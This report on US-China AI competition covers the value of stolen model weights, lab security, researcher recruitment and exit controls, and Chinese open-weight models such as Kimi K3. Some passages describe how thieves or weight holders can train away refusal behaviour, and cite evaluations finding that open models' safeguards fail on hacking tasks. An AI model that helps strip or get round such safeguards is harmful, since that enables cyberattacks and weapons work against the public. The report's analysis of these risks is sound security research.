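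Seven percent of the copies can still be a large number. Huawei's 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a model with one terabyte of weights would need at least eight chips. If each copy used 16 chips, to leave room for the text the model is working on, the roughly 105,000 910Cs at Horinger could hold about 6,500 copies. If the stolen model were five times as large, the same chips could hold about 1,300. Each copy can also work on many requests at once.

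How useful that would be depends on the job:

- **Weapons work.** An expert team designing a weapon needs good answers, not millions of them. One copy would be enough, and a thief could remove the model's habit of refusing by training it a little further. Banerjee lists biological weapons and mass surveillance among the likely misuses.
- **Hacking.** A few hundred copies could examine a great deal of software. The thief would also escape monitoring. Anthropic accused a Chinese state-backed group of using its coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Anthropic was able to detect that campaign because it ran on its own servers.
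- **AI research.** This takes much more compute, both for the copies and for the experiments they design. A state with a seventh of its rival's chips would get less out of the same model.
- **Selling access.** This is the least promising use. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could compete on price with OpenAI, which has far more chips and lower costs for each answer.

The seven-to-a-hundred ratio probably understates how well a thief could compete in AI research, because an American developer uses many of its chips to serve customers. If, for illustration, the developer kept 20% of its capacity for running models in its own research, a thief with 7% of the developer's total capacity could narrow the ratio to seven to twenty by using all of it for research. A government with no customers can concentrate its chips on research in a way that a company cannot.

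The thief could also distil the model using the probabilities behind every answer, as its owner can, and no one could close the thief's account or reduce the quality of the answers. But it would have to generate the answers on its own scarce chips instead of Anthropic's.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. If Chinese companies are six to nine months behind, stealing a model already on sale gives them, at best, what they would have built themselves within that time. The gap is already smaller for some tasks. In June 2026, security researchers found that a new model from the Chinese developer Z.AI could match the latest American models at finding security bugs, though it was behind at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. A copy of Mythos would have helped Chinese hackers less after that release than before it.

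An unreleased model would be worth more to a thief. Banerjee imagines a developer whose secret model makes its research five times faster, and argues that a state that stole the model could use it to overtake the leaders. The state's own research would speed up by less than a factor of five, because it has less compute for experiments. But it would still gain months that it could not get from distillation or a free model, since outsiders cannot query a model that its developer keeps private.

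Stealing the weights of even a released model can give a thief abilities that customers don't get. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but Anthropic runs filters around Fable. Someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos, including the hacking skills that Z.AI could not extract from Fable through its answers.

A state could also steal written accounts of discoveries made by AI models. Using them would take almost no compute, because the state would not need to run the models. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, which protects bank transfers and state secrets. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

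### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to think through a theft of model weights. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain starts 2026 at RAND's security level 2 and is working towards level 3. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

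In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese intelligence must decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights. If it steals the current model, OpenBrain might tighten its security so much that a second theft becomes impossible. If it waits for a better model, OpenBrain may tighten its security before the theft. China waits, and steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the transfer but fails to stop it, and the US government retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. OpenBrain has Agent-3 the next month, so the stolen model is already out of date.

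The theft still helps keep DeepCent close, about two months behind by the autumn, so OpenBrain's leaders and the American government feel unable to slow down when they find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is untrustworthy. In the scenario, the decisions encouraged by this small lead do more harm than anything China does with the stolen copy.

The scenario's dates and effect sizes are assumptions, and its result depends on AI research speeding up enormously in 2027, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Its assumption about security was reasonable, however. The December assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI slightly ahead of the fictional company's starting point, but still below the level needed to stop a state. The scenario's single well-timed theft is less certain. Banerjee makes a similar point about thieves having only one chance, but adds that they may have many because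 security is hard.

### Can a company keep a determined state out?

RAND judged in 2024 that protecting a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. Part of the difficulty is commercial, because a company that sells access to its model has to keep it online at all hours for millions of strangers.

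Some people think the companies are using this difficulty as an excuse. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers' spending on security does not match their warnings about the dangers of their models. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should make them. Her criticism is compatible with RAND's judgement, because a company that cannot reach level 5 before 2029 might still reach level 4, which would stop a state's routine operations and force it to commit its best people to each attempt.

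A company that cannot yet keep every intruder out can still slow the theft of model weights by limiting outgoing data. A billion English words take up about six gigabytes, so a research site limited to sending out that much data a day would need more than five months to leak a terabyte of weights. By then the developer would probably have a better model. The limit would be much weaker at a site that serves millions of customers, and it would not stop someone from stealing the hardware.

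Complete separation from the internet would give stronger protection and cause more disruption. Researchers use outside software, shared tools and AI agents that look things up online, and they would have to give up some of these or wait for someone to check each item and bring it in. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security. It has not published the productivity results, so the effect of strict security on its work is still unknown outside the company.

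As a rough calculation, suppose that strict security slowed a developer by 10%, so that it lost 1.2 months of progress a year. A theft could, at most, wipe out the United States' whole lead of six to nine months. Strict security would then be worthwhile if it prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a 13% to 20% chance of happening in a given year. That break-even point would halve if the slowdown were 5% and double if it were 20%. It would also be lower if the stolen model were dangerous for reasons other than the lost lead, as a model with Mythos's hacking skills would be.

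The trade-off is different for a single company. If it slows down to improve its security, its American competitors gain the 1.2 months and may win its customers, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. This is the strongest argument for Neuberger's view that security should be compulsory, because a common requirement would slow all the American developers together. Chinese developers would still gain those 1.2 months, and a badly designed rule could delay American developers by more than that without stopping any attacker.

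Defenders also have to keep up with attackers who use AI. Anthropic said in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that AI had removed much of state hackers' advantage over individuals in labour and tools. In its August report, the company predicted that attackers' abilities would improve faster than defences, and that AI developers' rapid expansion into new data centres, some less well protected than others, would give attackers more places to try. In October Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027, because it is now building its own.

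## Recruiting researchers and keeping them: DeepSeek, Tencent and Manus

Chinese companies can legally learn some of how the leading developers build their models by hiring people who already know. China has been trying to bring scientists home since the 1990s, and since 2025 it has also made it harder for AI researchers to leave. DeepSeek built its models with staff who had mostly trained in China. Tencent, the games and messaging company, hired two researchers from OpenAI. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, sold itself to Meta, but the Chinese government forced Meta to undo the purchase.

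### Knowledge that saves compute

A researcher who finds a way to get the same result with fewer calculations helps a company as much as extra chips would. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, is a well-documented example. V2 had 236 billion weights but used only 21 billion, about 9%, for each piece of text. A model normally stores notes on all the earlier text in the chip's fast memory, and DeepSeek's researchers compressed those notes by 93.3%.

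According to DeepSeek's summary of the work, reprinted in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), V2 cost 42.5% less to train than the company's previous large model. V2 also performed better and could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast. At that saving, 1,000 chips do the training work of about 1,740. The memory saving may matter even more now, because high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei lacks most.

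These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they compare V2 with a model it had published only four months earlier. Saving 42.5% every four months would give about a fivefold improvement in a year. That is within the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites for the whole field, so DeepSeek's researchers were keeping up with general progress in methods, but with far fewer chips than the leading developers.

In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the memory-saving design began as one young researcher's idea, which a team then spent months getting to work. DeepSeek published the method, so American developers could use it too. Such a method narrows the gap only while the side with more computing power hasn't adopted it or has less need of it.

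Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese companies have kept finding such methods. DeepSeek later designed a way for a model to look back over long texts with less computation, which Z.AI adopted, and Moonshot developed its own. Alibaba and Moonshot have also worked hard on storing weights as less precise numbers, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. American developers work on the same problems, but Chan thinks they are much more central for Chinese developers, "largely out of necessity". If so, the chip controls have helped Chinese developers build a skill that makes the controls less effective.

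Researchers also know what failed, and companies rarely publish this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. Someone who remembers which experiments failed can help a new employer avoid repeating them, without copying any files. This knowledge is more useful to a company short of chips, because it can run fewer experiments. It is also hard to get by distillation, since a model's answers reveal little about the designs its developer tried and dropped.

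### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, studied where DeepSeek had found its researchers. They listed the 223 people named on the company's five main papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025, and traced their careers through OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and listed institutions for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had no recorded affiliation outside China. Another 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only one year.

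The method can both undercount and overcount foreign experience. It treats a student who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there as someone who never left China. OpenAlex can also merge two people with the same name, which happens easily with Chinese names written in Latin letters. The American employers on Zegart and Johnston's list include a children's hospital, a maker of fuel cells and a Florida health company, all unlikely places for DeepSeek engineers to have worked. The list of researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States includes Liang, although public accounts place his career in China. Liang also told 36Kr that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The true share of DeepSeek staff who trained only in China is therefore probably higher than 55%, and the findings about American experience are less reliable.

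In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5%, or 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations. But only ten of the 31 researchers who worked on every paper were in that group, so the core of the team seems to have more foreign experience than the rest. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited. A company can build models close to the best in the world with mostly home-trained staff, and that finding is sound even if some authors were matched to the wrong affiliations.

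Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they treat this as an American failure to keep talent. The figure can't show such a failure, because they selected people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers and were therefore likely to be in China. Finding out how many Chinese researchers leave the United States requires a sample of people who were working there.

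### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

In December 2025, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, used such a sample to trace 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American universities and companies in 2019. They found that 87 were still at American institutions, a loss of a little over 2% a year during a period that included a pandemic, prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists and a boom in Chinese AI.

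The number who start out in China has grown, however. MacroPolo, another American think tank, studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and counted them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. In 2022, 47% of them had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Over the same period the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Even if everyone working in China in 2022 had also taken their first degree there, at least 40% of the Chinese-trained researchers must have been working elsewhere.

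The two sets of figures are compatible because most researchers who established themselves in the United States stayed, while a growing number of others never went. The DeepSeek study describes this second group, and a better American visa policy would come too late for most of them.

### Talent programmes before and after the chip controls

The Chinese state was recruiting researchers long before the chip controls. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talents Programme in 1994. In 2008 the Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered scientists abroad research money, high salaries and housing if they would work in China. The plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017, according to a US Senate investigation.

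Many recruits kept their American jobs, and some hid their Chinese ones. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. American suspicion led China to stop advertising the plan in 2018, but recruitment went on under other names. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (US$420,000 to US$700,000) and help buying a home. Linwei Ding applied to a local scheme in Shanghai while still at Google. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who do not need a job offer to get it.

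A 2023 study in *Science* found that the schemes' branch for young researchers attracted good scientists, though not the very best. Those who returned later led more publications than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mostly because China gave them more money and bigger teams. The study covered science in general, but in AI the best-paid jobs are in companies, and a state grant is worth a small fraction of what a Chinese technology company can offer.

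### Tencent's hires from OpenAI

Yao Shunyu, born in 1998, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at Princeton. According to Yu (2026), he joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents, AI systems that use other programs to carry out tasks. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Tencent had hired him. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* reports that Chinese media guessed his pay could exceed 100 million yuan (about US$14 million), which Tencent called a rumour.

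Tencent confirmed the appointment on 17 December 2025. According to Caixin Global (2026), he became chief AI scientist at 28, an unusually senior position for a researcher of that age. He reports to Tencent's president and heads new departments for language models and AI infrastructure. "It feels great to be back in China," he said in January, at his first public appearance in the job.

Zheng (2026) reported in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* that Tencent hired a second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, in July 2026 to work on models that handle images as well as text. That month Tencent also merged its language and multimodal teams into one department under Yao. By September Tian headed multimodal models and reported to Yao, according to TechNode (2026). Tian had also worked at Google Research and Google DeepMind, so he had experience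 inside two leading developers.

Tencent has not published anything that shows how much compute Yao and Tian have saved it. Their positions matter more than their number, because someone who decides which experiments a department runs can stop the wasteful ones. But Yao's knowledge of OpenAI's methods dates from 2025 at the latest, and such knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field. He also probably learned most of what he knows about agents from published research, including his own.

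Other companies have made similar hires. In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, to lead research on its models. A few prominent returns do not establish a general trend, and American companies recruit Chinese researchers on a larger scale. In mid-2025 Meta announced 11 recruits for its new superintelligence laboratory, seven of whom were born in China.

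### Permission to leave

In March 2025 the Chinese government advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, out of concern about leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Controls on DeepSeek staff followed. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies required leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get approval before going abroad. Such limits had previously applied mainly to officials, managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were also asking engineers to hand in their passports.

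In September China extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese account of another Bloomberg report. This is not a general travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. All these reports rest on unnamed sources, as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) makes clear, but China's newly published laws are consistent with them.

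The most important of these, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) has the text in Chinese and English. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception they could easily invoke in an AI case.

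Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far the order reaches. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) argue that the authorities need an actual violation and cannot ban someone from leaving China because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, reads the order in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even if no specific law has been broken. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan. But they also quote an older law that lets the government stop anyone whose departure it thinks may endanger national security or interests, with no violation needed. The narrower reading therefore gives little protection to an engineer whom the government wants to keep in China.

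Companies also face limits on sending technical staff across borders under outbound investment rules in force since 1 July, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to carry out a legal review before an employee joins a competitor overseas. The order could therefore affect an ordinary change of job.

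### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. The company moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about US$2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to WTOP (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry still opened an investigation in January 2026. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so Meta was mainly buying a product and the team that made it.

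In March 2026 the authorities called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Their staff in Singapore kept working for Meta without them. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency issued a one-line statement ordering the parties to undo the sale, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

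Meta obeyed, cutting Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would become an independent company again, and by September it was running under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

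Manus had moved its headquarters, and Meta had promised to remove the Chinese owners, but neither step put the company out of Beijing's reach. China had power over the founders because they were Chinese citizens who went to Beijing when officials called them. Americans may now be reluctant to buy companies with Chinese founders, which would keep those teams from working for American owners even if Beijing never blocks another sale.

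The same power has a drawback for China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report, notes that the curbs may push researchers with international ambitions to leave early in their careers, before the state considers them important. The curbs could also discourage researchers at American companies from returning. A researcher at OpenAI who is considering an offer like Yao's now has to consider that they would need permission to attend a conference abroad, and that their spouse might need it too.

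### The risk of losing people, and of driving them out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how many of their researchers were born in China, but the share is probably large. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, compared with 37% who had one from the United States.

Some of these people will go to Chinese companies, and the leading developers can do little about it. California, where most of the developers are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade secret law covers secrets that employees carry only in memory, but a developer would have trouble proving that a former employee had used one in Shenzhen. Someone who knew the design of an unreleased model, and which approaches had failed during its development, might save a rival months of work. The Chinese government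 could also put pressure on employees through relatives in China, and it has now shown it is willing to restrict the families of AI executives there.

A developer would lose more researchers by excluding Chinese researchers than by letting some of them leave. If it had 1,000 researchers, 380 of them Chinese-trained, and those 380 left at the rate in the Carnegie sample, it would lose about nine a year, not all of them to China. If it refused to employ Chinese-trained researchers, it would prevent those nine departures but lose all 380. This calculation unrealistically treats every departure as equally damaging. But a developer can limit what the few people whose departures would be most damaging could take with them by restricting who works on unreleased models, whatever their nationality.

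Suspicion can drive people out without any formal ban. In a survey published in 2023, about six in ten of some 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they had thought about leaving the country. A researcher at Anthropic who is also called Yao Shunyu left in 2025, citing the company's description of China as an adversary as one of the main reasons. He stayed with an American company, moving to Google DeepMind.

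American policy both attracts and deters foreign researchers. Foreign science graduates of American universities can work in the country for up to three years after their degree, and people of extraordinary ability can apply for a visa that has no annual limit. But the law limits applicants from any one country to 7% of each year's permanent residence permits for workers, so Chinese applicants wait for years. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, and within weeks President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In September 2025 Trump set a fee of US$100,000 on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual work visa for engineers. The government then exempted most people already in the country, including graduates of American universities, but not researchers whom companies wanted to hire from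 Beijing.

If the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had lasted, a Chinese citizen on an American work visa might have needed a government licence to use a model they had helped to build. A rule like that would give foreign researchers a practical reason to work elsewhere.

In a policy brief for HAI, Stanford's AI institute, Zegart and Johnston want the United States to invest again in attracting and keeping researchers. The Carnegie figures suggest that it still keeps most of those who come, so it may gain more by bringing more of them over as students. China's exit controls unexpectedly help American universities recruit these students, because the controls apply to people who are already prominent, and a 22-year-old student can usually still leave.

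## Giving models away: Kimi K3 and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

China now limits where its leading AI researchers can travel, but its companies give away much of what those researchers build. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world, and in November it published an improved version, K3.1 Pro. Publishing weights means losing control over who uses the model and for what, but it also lets a country short of chips spread its technology, because the model can run on other people's hardware.

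### Two releases in four months

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the model's page on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, about 4%, to process each piece of text. It therefore needs a lot of memory, but only as much processing power as a much smaller model.

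Researchers, private users and small companies can run K3 without paying. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than US$20 million over 12 months (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot calls K3 open-weight, a narrower term than open source. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. Moonshot published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, but not the training data.

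K3 performed close to the best American models on sale that summer, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot's own figures. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. The gap with Fable was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 53.3. K3 beat both on a test of long coding jobs, but a fallback model handled 35% of Fable's tasks. Moonshot ran some of these tests on H20s, chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

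K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot's engineers kept K3's basic design and trained the model much further. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored K3.1 Pro at 55 on its overall index, up from 44 for K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (the latter comparison is from Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

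Most of the improvement came in long jobs that involve using other programs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests such jobs, the score rose from 13% to 67%. K3.1 Pro is much weaker at scientific computing, where it scored 38.1 in Moonshot's own comparison, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high as an open-weight model and the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag keeps growing after release until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

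The lag is longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model made by Z.AI, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes estimates of both the general lag and the lag for hacking.

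| What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3 (China) | 95 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
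| Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Most of these figures are shorter than Dan Wang's estimate that China's models are six to nine months behind. One reason is that they compare publicly available models, while the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A company can also train a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the best models than it is in customers' experience.

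### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot said in October that it had deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its engineers had found that the model got better at attacking software as its general training went on. They traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks among the later exercises. They removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

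Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the published model with a version that had trained on everything. Each had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published one 81% and K3 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it removed only about a sixth of the new training's improvement over K3, and 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

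These results come from a test that Moonshot wrote and ran itself. Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 95% on one of its own security tests, compared with 58% for K3. On its broader index of hacking skills, it placed K3.1 Pro seven points ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, whereas Moonshot's test had put V4.1-Flash ahead, 85.7% to 81%. Moonshot and Artificial Analysis agree that K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, which matters more than its exact rank against V4.1-Flash.

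Moonshot says an open-weight model should not push hacking ability beyond what closed models can already do, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers make. But its principle sets only a relative limit, which rises whenever a closed developer releases a better hacking model.

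### What a country short of chips gains

Giving a model away shifts the cost of running it to its users. Holding K3's weights in memory takes at least 13 of Huawei's 910C chips. A company in Germany or Brazil that downloads K3 supplies its own hardware, which can include Nvidia chips that no Chinese company could freely import. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The larger ones need Moonshot's agreement to do this, so Moonshot can ask for a share of their income from K3 without owning or renting the chips.

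Outside developers also do some of the work of improving the models. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further for a particular language or task and publish the result, called a derivative. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers 1,981 American and Chinese models from one public ranking, of which outsiders made 1,792 from official releases. Alibaba pays for none of the computing time outsiders use to make Qwen derivatives, and it can study whatever they publish.

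Cheap models can also reduce rivals' income. In January 2026 Moonshot's K2.5 cost US$1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost US$4.81, though both had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. If customers switch or demand discounts, the leading developers have less money for their next training run. This could matter to China because it cannot outspend the United States. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least US$350 billion in 2025, against less than US$40 billion for China's main cloud companies.

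Her title refers to two feedback loops. In the first, wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots run cheap models and generate data about physical work, which developers use to improve the models at those tasks. American controls restrict the chips needed for the first loop but have little effect on the second.

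The main weakness in this argument is that users of open-weight models do not have to send anything back, and many choose these models because their data stays on their own machines. Alibaba learns from the derivatives that people publish but does not see what a German manufacturer does in private. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, handle their customers' requests themselves. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects closed developers to dominate at least one technical area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. The second loop is more plausible than the first because it does not depend on foreign users, but only if Chinese companies share their factory data with the developers.

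### Who uses the models

The best public data on adoption comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and sorted the models by the country of the developer's headquarters. The report used historical figures from the site and then its own daily counts. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

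Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82%. China's other open-weight models together had about 208 million, well below the American total. Qwen also had by far the largest share of new derivatives of any model family, reaching 69% in February 2026.

A download is only a rough sign of use. Automated test programs repeatedly fetch the same small models, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds only one to the count. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which can run on a good personal computer. Lambert and Brand compared each larger model with others of similar size. American models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek V3.2 did badly. Lambert and Brand campaign for investment in open models, so they have some interest in showing that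 China is ahead, but anyone can check the download counts.

Figures from OpenRouter, which measure actual use, show the same trend. Among the open-weight models it serves, the Chinese share of text processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out that OpenRouter attracts independent developers and start-ups that watch their costs. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of what large companies use.

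Scientific papers show more directly who chose which model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers and trained software to separate those that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.2% used OpenAI's GPT and 22% used Qwen. Only 19 of 16,125 papers used Kimi.

The growth was strongest in China. After adjustment for date and field, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The foreign share is still substantial for models that barely existed three years earlier.

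Very large models spread more slowly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period. Kimi gives China a place near the top of the rankings, but small Qwen models account for most of the spread of Chinese models.

### State policy and company motives

The Chinese state encourages open models but did not start the practice. According to Luong, the State Council's 2025 AI+ Initiative made adoption across the economy the main goal of China's AI policy. Regional governments have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the authorities subsidise users' access to models. President Xi Jinping has also made open source part of China's diplomacy. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise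 Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted the model on the city's website as "open-source", a term Moonshot had avoided.

The companies have commercial reasons to give models away that would apply without any government policy. Moonshot and DeepSeek are much less well known abroad than OpenAI, and releasing a free model is an inexpensive way to advertise. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in Beijing may run a Chinese model on their own machines. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so a company that publishes its weights gives up less income at home than an American company would.

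Moonshot has made its licences more restrictive as its models have improved. The K2 licence, from July 2025, required only that the largest commercial users display the model's name. The K3 licence requires big hosting companies to reach a deal with Moonshot first. Alibaba has gone further with its best model, Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that when Alibaba launched it in November 2026, the company claimed it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but did not publish the weights. Alibaba can sell access to a strong model through its own large cloud business, and its small free Qwen models attract developers who may later pay.

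Alibaba kept its flagship model closed, so Beijing does not require open release. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to the chip shortage. Alibaba's decision suggests that companies publish weights while doing so helps them catch up, and that some will stop once they have a product worth protecting.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor requests, filter answers, ban users or withdraw the model. The main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which UK AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily.

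UK AISI met few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, and V4-Pro's refusals did not persist when the institute repeated the tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

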